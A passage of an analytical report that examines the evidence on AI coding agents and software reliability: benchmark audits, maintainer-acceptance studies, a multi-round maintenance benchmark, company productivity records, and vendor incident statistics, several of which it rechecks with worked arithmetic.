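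OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the set. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

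The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen for being hard. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the problems OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws. If none of those 82 could be solved honestly, an agent that honestly solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models were not solving the problems from the description alone. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned the release notes of a later version of the software, which contained the detail missing from the description. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems, so they had evidently seen those problems in training. Nobody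 can say how much flawed tests lowered a given model's score or how much memory raised it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the company's earlier recommendation that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It reports that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, but that many of the tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents and checked by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks and the agents in 4.1%, a difference that deserves some attention from anyone planning to let AI check AI's tests.

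A pass rate of 80.3% means that the best model failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 200 tasks that the agents flagged as broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of the flagged tasks. Some of its answers to those may have been good, but there is no way to tell which from the score.

These scoring flaws persist as models improve, and they matter more, because once agents pass four-fifths of the problems, much of what is left to measure is in problems that are scored incorrectly. The same flaws may occur in a company's own tests. OpenAI points out that developers on the open-source projects often write tests to check one specific change, and that the conversation around the change explains the rest. An agent that works from the tests and a short description doesn't have that conversation.

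### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainer

In a separate study, METR (2026) compared the automatic scoring of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of software maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the changes had passed the tests. For each change, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or request revisions, and why.

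The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by this figure, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After that adjustment, the agents' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests (standard error 2.7, or an interval of roughly 19 to 30 points). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that pass the tests.

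The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR treats the 68% as exact even though it comes from only 47 changes. METR's figures imply a gap of about 16 points if the true rate is 55%, and about 29 points if it is 80%.

The gap's effect on reliability depends on why maintainers rejected the changes. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which slows later work but does not cause an outage. They found that other changes broke different code or did not solve the problem, despite passing the tests. Without human review, those faults would have gone through.

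The comparison put the agents at an important disadvantage because each had a single attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. METR says it does not claim a limit on what agents can do, and it expects that better instructions would remove many of the problems. The comparison was lenient in other respects, as the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for.

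The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more capable ones have followed. METR saw code quality improve from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, so a repeat with current models might well find a smaller gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers. METR also estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that estimate has a standard error of 5.5, and the difference is no longer significant when METR counts only the models that led at their release. This evidence is too weak to predict whether the gap will grow or close.

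The 68% figure suggests that tests miss things maintainers notice, but also that a maintainer's approval depends a good deal on who reviews a change and when. This complicates both sides of the argument about review. A company that keeps human review as its main safeguard needs to know how often two of its own reviewers would agree.

### Maintaining a codebase through many rounds

SWE-bench tests a single change, so a clumsy fix that will obstruct the next developer scores as well as a clean one. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, introduces a benchmark in which an agent has to build on its own earlier changes. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories. In each task, the agent has up to 20 rounds to turn one version of the code into a later one. The two versions are an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart in the repository's history.

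In each round, one agent looks at which tests of the final version still fail and writes at most five requirements in plain language. A second agent changes the code to meet them. The next round starts from the resulting code.

The score for a round measures progress towards the final version. Suppose the code passes 80 tests at the start and the real final version passes 100. An agent that gets to 90 has covered half the distance and scores 0.5. If it breaks things and falls to 72, it has lost 8 of the original 80 and scores −0.1. The overall score is a weighted average over the rounds,

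score = Σ γⁱ a(i) ÷ Σ γⁱ

where a(i) is the score for round i, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Take two agents, one of which scores 0.6 and then 0.2, and the other 0.2 and then 0.6. With γ = 1, both average 0.4. With γ = 2, the first gets 0.33 and the second 0.47. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of some companies' models fell as γ rose, which suggests that those models do well early and pay for it later.

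A regression occurs when a change makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout the whole process in fewer than 25% of tasks. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

If each of 20 rounds carried the same independent risk, a 6.7% chance of a regression per round would leave only 25% of tasks free of regressions (0.933²⁰ ≈ 0.25), and a 3.4% chance would leave half of them free. So a model can rarely cause a regression in any one round and still break something in most long tasks. Chen and colleagues found that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, though for 11 they also tended to affect a smaller share of the tests.

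The tests caught these regressions, so the regressions are not production failures either. In a company with a working release pipeline, the tests would stop the change before it reached customers. Human developers break tests too, and a fair comparison would measure how often they do so under the same rules. The benchmark does show how much an agent's work over many rounds depends on good tests, because without them every one of these regressions would have gone unnoticed.

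Chen and colleagues found that the successful solutions from all 20 models scored worse than the human ones on an index of maintainability, although 15 models did better on tidy formatting. Borg and colleagues found no such difference in maintainability, but they studied developers who used AI as an assistant on a small application, whereas the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment did all the work. The index is also only a formula based partly on how many branches the code has. Borg and colleagues cite work of their own in which another score predicted maintainability better, though that score belongs to CodeScene, where Borg works. The time the next person takes to work on the code is better evidence than either score, but nobody in the *SWE-CI* experiment had to take over the code.

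Within each company's range, newer models always scored higher, and the 2026 models made larger gains than earlier ones. The exact percentages will soon be out of date, if they aren't already, but any remaining risk per change will still add up over a long series of changes.

### Testing a component whose output varies

The tests discussed so far check code, and they work much the same whoever wrote it. Once an agent has finished the refund code, the code stays the same, so the same order gives the same refund every time and one test run is enough to check that case. There are exceptions, such as faults that depend on timing, but developers treat a test that passes only sometimes as itself a defect.

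An AI component in the running system may respond differently to the same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the shop lets an AI agent read customers' messages and decide which items they want to return, a single passing test shows only that the agent got it right that time.

Suppose the agent picks the wrong item in 2% of runs. If the runs are independent, a team that tests it 50 times has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no errors. If the shop then uses the agent to handle 10,000 returns a month, it can expect about 200 wrong ones.

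With 50 clean runs, the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault rate above about 5.8%, because at that rate 50 clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 2% or more takes 149 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% or more takes about 3,000. The runs must also resemble what customers will write, because 50 repeats of one polite message don't show how the software handles an angry one that mentions three orders.

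The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time will solve it in all 64 runs only 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). Some problems that a model fails in at least one run may therefore be ones it solves almost every time.

Updates are even harder to test. Developers can check a change to the shop's fixed code by rerunning the old tests and looking for any that now fail. But when the AI component changes, perhaps because its supplier has released a new model, the team has to compare the fault rates of the two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, for example, it needs about 1,100 runs of each version. If it reruns only its 50 examples and sees one fault instead of none, it has learned almost nothing about whether the fault rate changed.

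A test of an AI component needs a target, such as fewer than 1 wrong item in 1,000, and enough runs to check it. But fixed code can enforce some rules however the agent behaves. If the code blocks any refund larger than the payment, ordinary tests can check that limit, though they can't catch a wrong refund within it.

### Failures too rare, slow or collective for a trial

The failures that matter most to a company are usually rare, and trials are too small to measure them reliably. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, about 123 with AI and 123 without. If 5% of changes made without AI later caused a failure, and AI doubled that rate, we would expect about 6 failures without AI and 12 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. A lost database, which might follow one change in 100,000, would almost certainly not occur in a trial of this size. None of the trials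 described here included releasing the code to customers and recording what failed afterwards.

A second difficulty is that the experiments were short. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within about an hour, and the developers in the maintainability experiment mostly finished within five hours. Practitioners describe comprehension debt as building up over months, as people leave and nobody rereads the code. A longer trial would need some participants to work without AI for months, and people who will do that are already hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to stop it.

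Borg and colleagues describe a larger trial by Cui and colleagues, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company for two to eight months. Developers with GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The only measure of quality was the share of builds that succeeded, which was lower with Copilot at Accenture but no different across the three companies together. A successful build shows little more than that the code fits together and passes whatever automatic checks the company has.

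Randomising individual developers inside a company can also hide the longer review waits that queueing theory predicts. Suppose half of the shop's developers get AI and open twice as many pull requests, and the same two reviewers handle everyone's work. The queue grows, and pull requests from both halves wait longer than they did before the trial. A comparison between the halves would therefore find no difference in waiting time.

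## Company records before and after AI adoption

Unlike the trials, company records cover years of ordinary work and what happens after a developer opens a pull request, including who reviewed it, how long it waited and whether anyone later reverted it. But nobody assigned AI at random, and companies buy the tools while they are also hiring, reorganising and setting new targets. Researchers have to separate the effect of AI from everything else, and their estimates depend a good deal on how they do it.

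### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Ana opens 20 pull requests in May, starts using AI in June and opens 30 in July. Her output has risen by 50%, but July may have been a busy month for everyone. Ben, who hasn't started using AI, goes from 10 to 12 over the same period, a rise of 20%. If Ana's output would also have risen by 20% without AI, she would have opened 24, so AI accounts for the increase from 24 to 30, a gain of 25%. The method compares only changes, so it doesn't matter that Ben opens fewer pull requests than Ana. It assumes that without AI both would have changed at the same rate, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

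Researchers can check whether Ana's and Ben's output moved in step before June, but not whether it would have stayed in step afterwards without AI. If Ana started using AI because she had just taken on a large new project, the project might have raised her output even without AI, and researchers using this method would attribute the whole rise to AI.

In a real company, people start using AI in different months, so researchers line up each person's records by their own first month of use. This "staggered" version of the method can produce an error that is easy to miss. Suppose Ben had started using AI in January and was still getting faster with practice. Part of his 20% would then be an effect of AI, and subtracting it would understate Ana's gain. Newer estimators avoid this error by comparing each new user only with people who have not started yet. Once nearly everyone has started, though,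 few people are left for comparison, and they may be unusual.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company paid for two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use. A study by He and colleagues uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with monthly logs of who used the tools. The main analysis covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. According to the logs, 451 of them used the tools at some point and 113 never did.

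The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. New hires don't explain the increase, because the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3-fold. But these figures reflect all changes at the company over those months, including any that AI didn't cause.

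In He and colleagues' main estimate, the gain within each developer's own record is smaller, at 1.46 times. The estimate compares developers with colleagues in the same calendar month and applies to the level of AI use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by about another 31% as the developer accumulated AI-written code (1.12 × 1.31 ≈ 1.46). The initial jump is stronger evidence of an effect of AI than the later rise. The later rise is partly circular, because a developer who ships more for any reason also accumulates more AI-written lines, and He and colleagues treat it as an association.

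They also estimated the average gain over all the months in which a developer used AI, including the early ones when the gain was still small. That average varies widely with the choice of comparison:

| Comparison | Average gain with AI |
|---|---|
| With the developer's own earlier output, adjusting once for the period after the goal was set | 42% |
| Also with colleagues in the same calendar month | 22% |
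| Only with colleagues who had not yet started (Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator) | 18%, not statistically significant |
| Only with colleagues who had not yet started (Borusyak estimator) | 14%, borderline (p < 0.10) |

The estimates in the last two rows are lower because output rose steeply in early 2026 among both users and non-users, and these estimators treat the shared rise as an effect of time rather than of AI. He and colleagues think this understates a gain that grows with use. The comparison group also included some AI use. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in the tool logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as created by AI, and counting such pull requests as AI use raises the 42% to 51%. But pressure to reach the same target may also have led non-users to open more pull requests. The records are fairly good evidence that AI raised output at this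 company, but much weaker evidence of the size of the increase.

A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) also found that engineers opened roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most heavily, according to a summary by He and colleagues. A busy week could increase both AI use and pull requests, so AI may have caused only part of that difference.

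He and colleagues found no sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, although a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. However, longer pull requests may only mean wordier code, and He and colleagues could not count finished features because they had no records from the company's task tracker. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The additional fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI-written code.

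The gain also depended on the age of the code. It was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% (not statistically significant) in older ones. A company with mostly old code and a fixed budget for AI can therefore expect a smaller gain, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### Who reviewed the extra pull requests

The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, because the company had more developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to about 21%.

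Because the total grew so much, these percentages hide what happened to the amount of review. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, the company later had about 310, which break down roughly as follows:

| Human review | Of 100 before | Of 310 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

After AI adoption, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but reviewers as a group could not keep up, and about nine times as many pull requests had no human review at all. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approving about twice as many pull requests without comment.

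In 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. It fell again in early 2026, mostly because fewer changes went through careful human review. For pull requests that did get a substantive review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026, so the fall in the overall figure does not mean the review problem was over.

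Some of the fall in human review may have been sensible. If the company let AI approve small, easily reversed changes and had people review the risky ones, it could have lost little protection while people reviewed a smaller share. He and colleagues report that the company began using automatic approval late in the period, but they did not test whether the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The fall in human review therefore doesn't seem to have come from people giving AI's work less scrutiny.

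### Why flat reverts don't establish unchanged quality

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. If lighter review had let many more faults through, one might expect that share to have risen, as developers undid more changes. He et al. take the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other harms.

The share of changes a company reverts can stay the same while the share that are faulty rises. Staff revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is the best repair. For example, a company might merge 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. Its staff notice 40 of the faults and revert half of those, for 20 reverts, or 2% of changes. Later it merges 3,000 changes, 300 of them faulty, but staff now read less of the code and notice only 120 of the faults. They again revert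 half, for 60 reverts, still 2% of changes. The share of faulty changes has doubled from 5% to 10%, and the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 10 to 180.

Developers may also make repairs differently when an agent can write a fix in minutes. They may prefer to correct the faulty code and keep the rest of the change, and the company's records would then show a bug fix rather than a revert. An engineer who rolls a service back may also leave no revert in the codebase. Some faults surface only months later, and the records end in April 2026, when output was at its highest.

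The number of reverts also grew, though their share of pull requests fell. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

They found that pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This is less reassuring than it looks, because it does not show how often somebody later reverted AI's work. Developers can usually create a revert by pressing a button, so they do not need AI to write one.

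He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes that followed within a week of a merge. After merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors opened more pull requests of every kind, but the excess was no greater for fixes than for new features (a difference of 0.3 percentage points, p = 0.78). This check is useful but coarse, because it counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository, whether or not they touch the same code. Authors opened a fix within a week of about 45% of pull requests anyway, so a modest increase in real repair work would be hard to detect. The records don't cover outages, customer complaints or lost data, which would be more direct evidence of reliability.

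### More code but no measurable rise in finished tasks

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees between 2021 and March 2026. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), their data came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering work, and included 300 million events such as commits and pull requests.

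According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the researchers combined direct measurements of AI use with activity on GitHub, where many companies keep their code, to find when each company began using code completion and when it began using coding agents. They then applied difference-in-differences to companies that adopted at different times.

| After companies adopted coding agents | Change |
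|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed tasks and features | No statistically significant change |

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the time to merge as 7.03 days before AI adoption and 10.48 days after. Chen and Stratton conclude that limits later in the process absorb the gains from faster coding, and that review is the bottleneck. They expect the bottleneck to shrink considerably if AI's code improves enough to need less checking, but Infobae reports that their data do not show such an improvement yet.

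The rise in pull requests is far smaller than at the company that set out to double its output, partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole companies. If 40% of a company's developers use agents and each of them opens 50% more pull requests, the company's total rises by only 20%. A company-wide measure also includes losses that a comparison between developers misses. For example, a senior engineer may write less code because she spends an extra day a week reviewing other people's AI-written code.

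The lack of a statistically significant change in completed work is important, but it does not rule out a modest gain, especially when companies vary as much as these do. The measure is the rate at which companies close "issues" and "epics" in tracking tools such as Jira, where an issue is usually a single task and an epic is a larger feature made up of several. The number of tasks a team closes also depends partly on how many its managers write down. If they plan 50 tasks a month, developers who work faster may finish those 50 more thoroughly instead of closing more. Chen and Stratton did check whether tasks had become larger or more complex, and they found no change, according to UA.News' *Study*, a summary of Ars Technica's coverage.

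By the end of the period, 95% of the companies had adopted coding agents, so few companies without agents were left to compare with in the most recent months, when the models were most capable. The 49% figure may therefore be a better guide to the first year or so of using agents than to late 2026.

An earlier version of the study had a different result on speed. Jellyfish, describing a preliminary paper that covered 500 companies and 100,000 engineers, wrote that AI made coding faster, that code quality did not seem to suffer, and that pull requests were moving through the process more quickly in its own data too. The reversal may be due to agents, which can open pull requests that nobody has read, or to the later version's larger sample or later dates. Both versions found that companies did not ship significantly more features.

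Jellyfish suggests that developers may be using the time they save to test, review more thoroughly and repair old code. If so, the missing features would be a good sign for reliability. This would fit the longer reviews and extra comments, but it doesn't explain why reviewers send back nearly twice the share of pull requests.

### From commits to releases and downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output further, to the release of finished software and its use by the public. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. By 2025, many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, which would make them a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each new AI user with a developer from the same week a year earlier, matched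 on activity over the previous 12 weeks.

A developer might adopt a tool just when starting a burst of work, which would make the burst look like an effect of the tool. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues required each adopter's matched developer to be similarly active on the adoption date, and ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI.

They found large gains in coding and much smaller ones in finished software. With all three kinds of tool (code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), developers produced:

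| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that each stage needs human work that AI cannot easily replace. They model this with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

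output = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here A is the work that reaches a stage from the one before, H is the human effort at that stage, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is near zero when neither input is much use without the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so ρ is −3. With equal weights, output is 1 when A and H are both 1. Doubling A while H stays at 1 raises output to 1.21, and no increase in A can raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any fixed weights give a ceiling. A company could get past it only by adding human effort or by letting AI do more of the later stage.

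A low elasticity is consistent with review and release being bottlenecks, but it could have other causes. Some projects release on a fixed schedule. A team that releases once a month and doubles the changes in each release gives its users more new software without increasing the number of releases. Some of the extra commits may also have gone into experiments that nobody meant to release. The records are mostly from public projects and leave out the internal systems on which most companies run. Demirer and colleagues disclose that Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which sells GitHub Copilot, although the small gain in releases does not flatter the company.

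Because released software may go unused, Demirer and colleagues also tracked the number and use of new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new applications had risen since mid-2025 in every marketplace except SourceForge, where it had changed little. Total use, measured by ratings or downloads in an application's first three months, had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience.

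The new applications may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data are also poor evidence of reliability, because a company's payment service can become much more or less dependable without any change in how many people download its app, and a sound application can fail because nobody wanted it.

### Thinner review at one company, tougher review at many

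At the company He and colleagues studied, a smaller share of pull requests got a written comment from a person after AI adoption. Across the companies Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests drew more comments, and reviewers sent more pull requests back. These findings seem to conflict.

The findings conflict partly because He and colleagues measure the share of pull requests with any substantive review, while Chen and Stratton measure the average number of comments. Suppose reviewers leave two comments on each of 39 pull requests out of 100, for a total of 78. Later they leave five comments on each of only 21 out of 100, for a total of 105. The average number of comments has risen by 35%, even though the share of pull requests with a comment has almost halved. Data from He and colleagues fit this pattern. After the company set its goal, the average number of human comments on a developer's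 pull requests rose, with the average plus one increasing by about 40%.

AI reviewers may account for part of the 35% rise in comments per pull request. Infobae reports that AI wrote 23% of review comments at Chen and Stratton's companies by March 2026. If the rise includes those comments and AI wrote none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.77 ≈ 1.04). This explanation fits the change requests less well, because Infobae describes them as coming from human reviewers.

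AI also did more of the reviewing at the company with the doubling goal. Review bots wrote about half of all comments there, against 23% across Chen and Stratton's companies, and the company eventually let AI approve some changes. Although 80% of Chen and Stratton's companies used some AI review, people still did most of the checking. How much these companies used AI review is unclear. Infobae reports that AI took part in reviewing 10.8% of pull requests, while UA.News reports that AI agents were responsible for 10.8% of them, which could mean that the agents wrote them. If Infobae is right, the share is far below the 84% at the company with the doubling goal.

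Unlimited tools probably contributed by raising the volume of work. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code at He and colleagues' company rose from $42 to $856 per developer, the latter being roughly $19 per pull request. In Chen and Stratton's companies, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of employees who review rose by 14%. With staff numbers roughly constant, each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests (1.23 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.08). Reviewers can absorb an 8% increase by letting the queue grow a little, but they can't absorb a doubling, which is what happened at the company with unlimited tools.

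In the simple queueing model, an 8% heavier load could account for the 49% longer wait if reviewers were already busy about 80% of the time. But pull requests sent back for changes also take longer, even without a queue. Adding reviewers would shorten a queue but would do little about poor drafts.

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) favours poor drafts as the explanation for a near doubling in requests for changes, because pull requests did not get larger. It also says companies may have tightened their approval rules after outages. Both explanations are plausible, but the magazine labels the article as AI-generated, so it is weak support for either. Reviewers may also ask for more changes because agents can make them quickly, in which case the increase would reflect higher standards rather than worse drafts. For example, a reviewer who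 once let an awkward function name pass to save a colleague half an hour may now ask for a better one because an agent can supply it in a minute.

He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests went through no more rounds of review than others by the same author in the same month. This seems to count against the idea that AI drafts are poor, but the comparison would not detect reviewers becoming stricter about everybody's code, or developers starting to use AI without applying the label.

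The doubling goal may have encouraged lighter review. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests, so a reviewer who sent a change back kept that number down. He and colleagues show that output barely changed at the time of the announcement, but they could not isolate the goal's effect on reviewers because it applied to the whole company at once.

The two patterns may also be stages of the same process. In 2025, He and colleagues' company looked much like the average company in Chen and Stratton's data, with more pull requests and longer waits. It later let a large share of its changes skip human review, and its overall waiting times fell. Other companies may still be at the earlier stage, or they may have chosen to keep their reviewers and accept the delay. Sorting the companies in Chen and Stratton's data by how much of their review AI does could help distinguish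 these possibilities. If the stages are real, individual companies should move from longer waits and more comments to shorter waits and fewer human reviews once they allow automatic approval. If human review declines just as much at companies that never allow automatic approval, it can't be the main reason for the decline.

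## Delivery and incident data published by tool vendors

The academic records mostly end when a team merges, reverts or releases a change. Companies that sell tools for building, running or measuring software can follow changes further, to failed builds, repair times and incidents (problems in production that need a response). They publish their findings partly to sell those tools. Most of their figures compare customers' recent results with earlier ones and have no comparison group that did not adopt AI.

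### Incidents and review times at Faros's customers

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of automatically logged records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells a platform for managing engineering work with AI. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI adoption with the two of highest.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI adoption |
|---|---|
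| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Comparing each team with itself removes lasting differences between teams, such as skill, but not changes over time. AI adoption rose during those two years, so the quarters with low adoption are mostly the early ones, and the difference attributed to AI includes the effects of anything else that changed in between, such as job cuts or a new system that logs more minor incidents. Using difference-in-differences, Chen and Stratton estimated that the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. That is far smaller than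 the 200% rise in Faros's average review time, though the two measures differ slightly.

Faros reported only measures with data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use. This rule leaves out measures that showed no clear change, including the change failure rate, which matters a great deal here. Faros acknowledges in *How to use DORA's AI ROI calculator* that it found no statistically significant movement in that rate.

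### Do the incident figures agree?

The bug figures are consistent with each other. If developers merge 16.2% more pull requests and each pull request has 28.7% more bugs, bugs per developer should rise by about 50% (1.162 × 1.287 ≈ 1.50), close to the reported 54%.

The two incident figures do not agree. Pull requests per developer rose by 16.2% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%, so incidents per developer should have almost quadrupled (1.162 × 3.427 ≈ 3.98), but monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%. For both incident figures to be true of the same teams taken together, the number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 ≈ 0.46). Because pull requests per developer rose, that could happen only if the teams had lost most of their developers.

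The two figures may come from different companies, since each measure needed only six. Another possible explanation is that Faros averaged the teams' percentage changes. Its account of its methods explains how it calculated each team's change but not how it combined them. Two invented teams show how much this can matter:

| | Team A | Team B | Average of the two changes | Both teams together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
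| Pull requests | 100 → 20 (−80%) | 100 → 220 (+120%) | +20% | 200 → 240 (+20%) |
| Incidents | 2 → 2 (0%) | 5 → 11 (+120%) | +60% | 7 → 13 (+86%) |
| Incidents per pull request | 2% → 10% (+400%) | 5% → 5% (0%) | +200% | 3.5% → 5.4% (+55%) |

The averages closely resemble Faros's three figures, but the two teams' combined rate rose by 55%, not 200%. The whole rise in the average comes from Team A, which merged fewer pull requests but had no more incidents than before.

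Faros describes its figure as a more than threefold rise in the probability of an incident for every merged pull request. Its other figures make that hard to believe. Monthly incidents rose 57.9% and pull requests per developer rose 16.2%, so if the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request rose about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36). This rough estimate is close to the 28.7% rise in bugs per pull request.

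Even a 36% rise in incidents per pull request may not mean that the code got worse, because pull requests also became 51% larger. Incidents per changed line could therefore have fallen slightly (1.36 ÷ 1.51 ≈ 0.90). Faros says it has yet to examine whether larger pull requests account for most of the deterioration. However, customers are affected by the total number of incidents, and a 58% rise in that total would be serious whatever its cause.

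In the roughly 10% of the dataset that records releases, weekly releases fell by about 11%. With fewer releases and no clear change in the share that fail, the number of failed releases should not have risen much, if at all. The extra incidents may come from companies outside that 10%, or from causes other than releases.

Cortex's *Engineering in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a much smaller rise in incidents per pull request, 23.5%. Cortex sells software for tracking a company's services and who owns them. The report also found 20% more pull requests per author, which implies about 48% more incidents per author (1.235 × 1.20 ≈ 1.48). It reports a 30% rise in the change failure rate, for example from 5% to 6.5%. Cortex counts only releases that end in a rollback as failures, so the rate excludes faults that a team repairs with a quick fix.

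Cortex's result is close to the 36% estimate from Faros's data but supports it only weakly. Cortex says only that the metrics come from "multiple organizations". It calls the comparison year-over-year but dates it from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, which is five quarters. It doesn't separate teams that use AI from teams that don't.

### DORA's return-on-investment report

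Some readers have credited Faros's incident figures to DORA, which can make them look like an independent finding. In *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, the blogger 7ynk3r cites DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. The Faros and DORA reports came out within days of each other in April 2026, but DORA's contains no incident figures and does not mention Faros. It relies on DORA's 2025 survey for the link between AI and delivery instability.

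DORA's report is a guide to estimating whether AI tools pay for themselves. DORA expects a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises. The dip is a real loss of working time while developers learn the tools, check AI's code and adapt testing and approval to a larger volume of changes, whereas the dip that Brynjolfsson and colleagues described came from mismeasurement. In the report's sample calculation, 500 staff who each cost $176,000 a year lose 15% of their productivity for three months, at a cost of $3.3 million.

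The calculation also includes the cost of failed releases:

cost = releases × change failure rate × hours to recover × cost per hour

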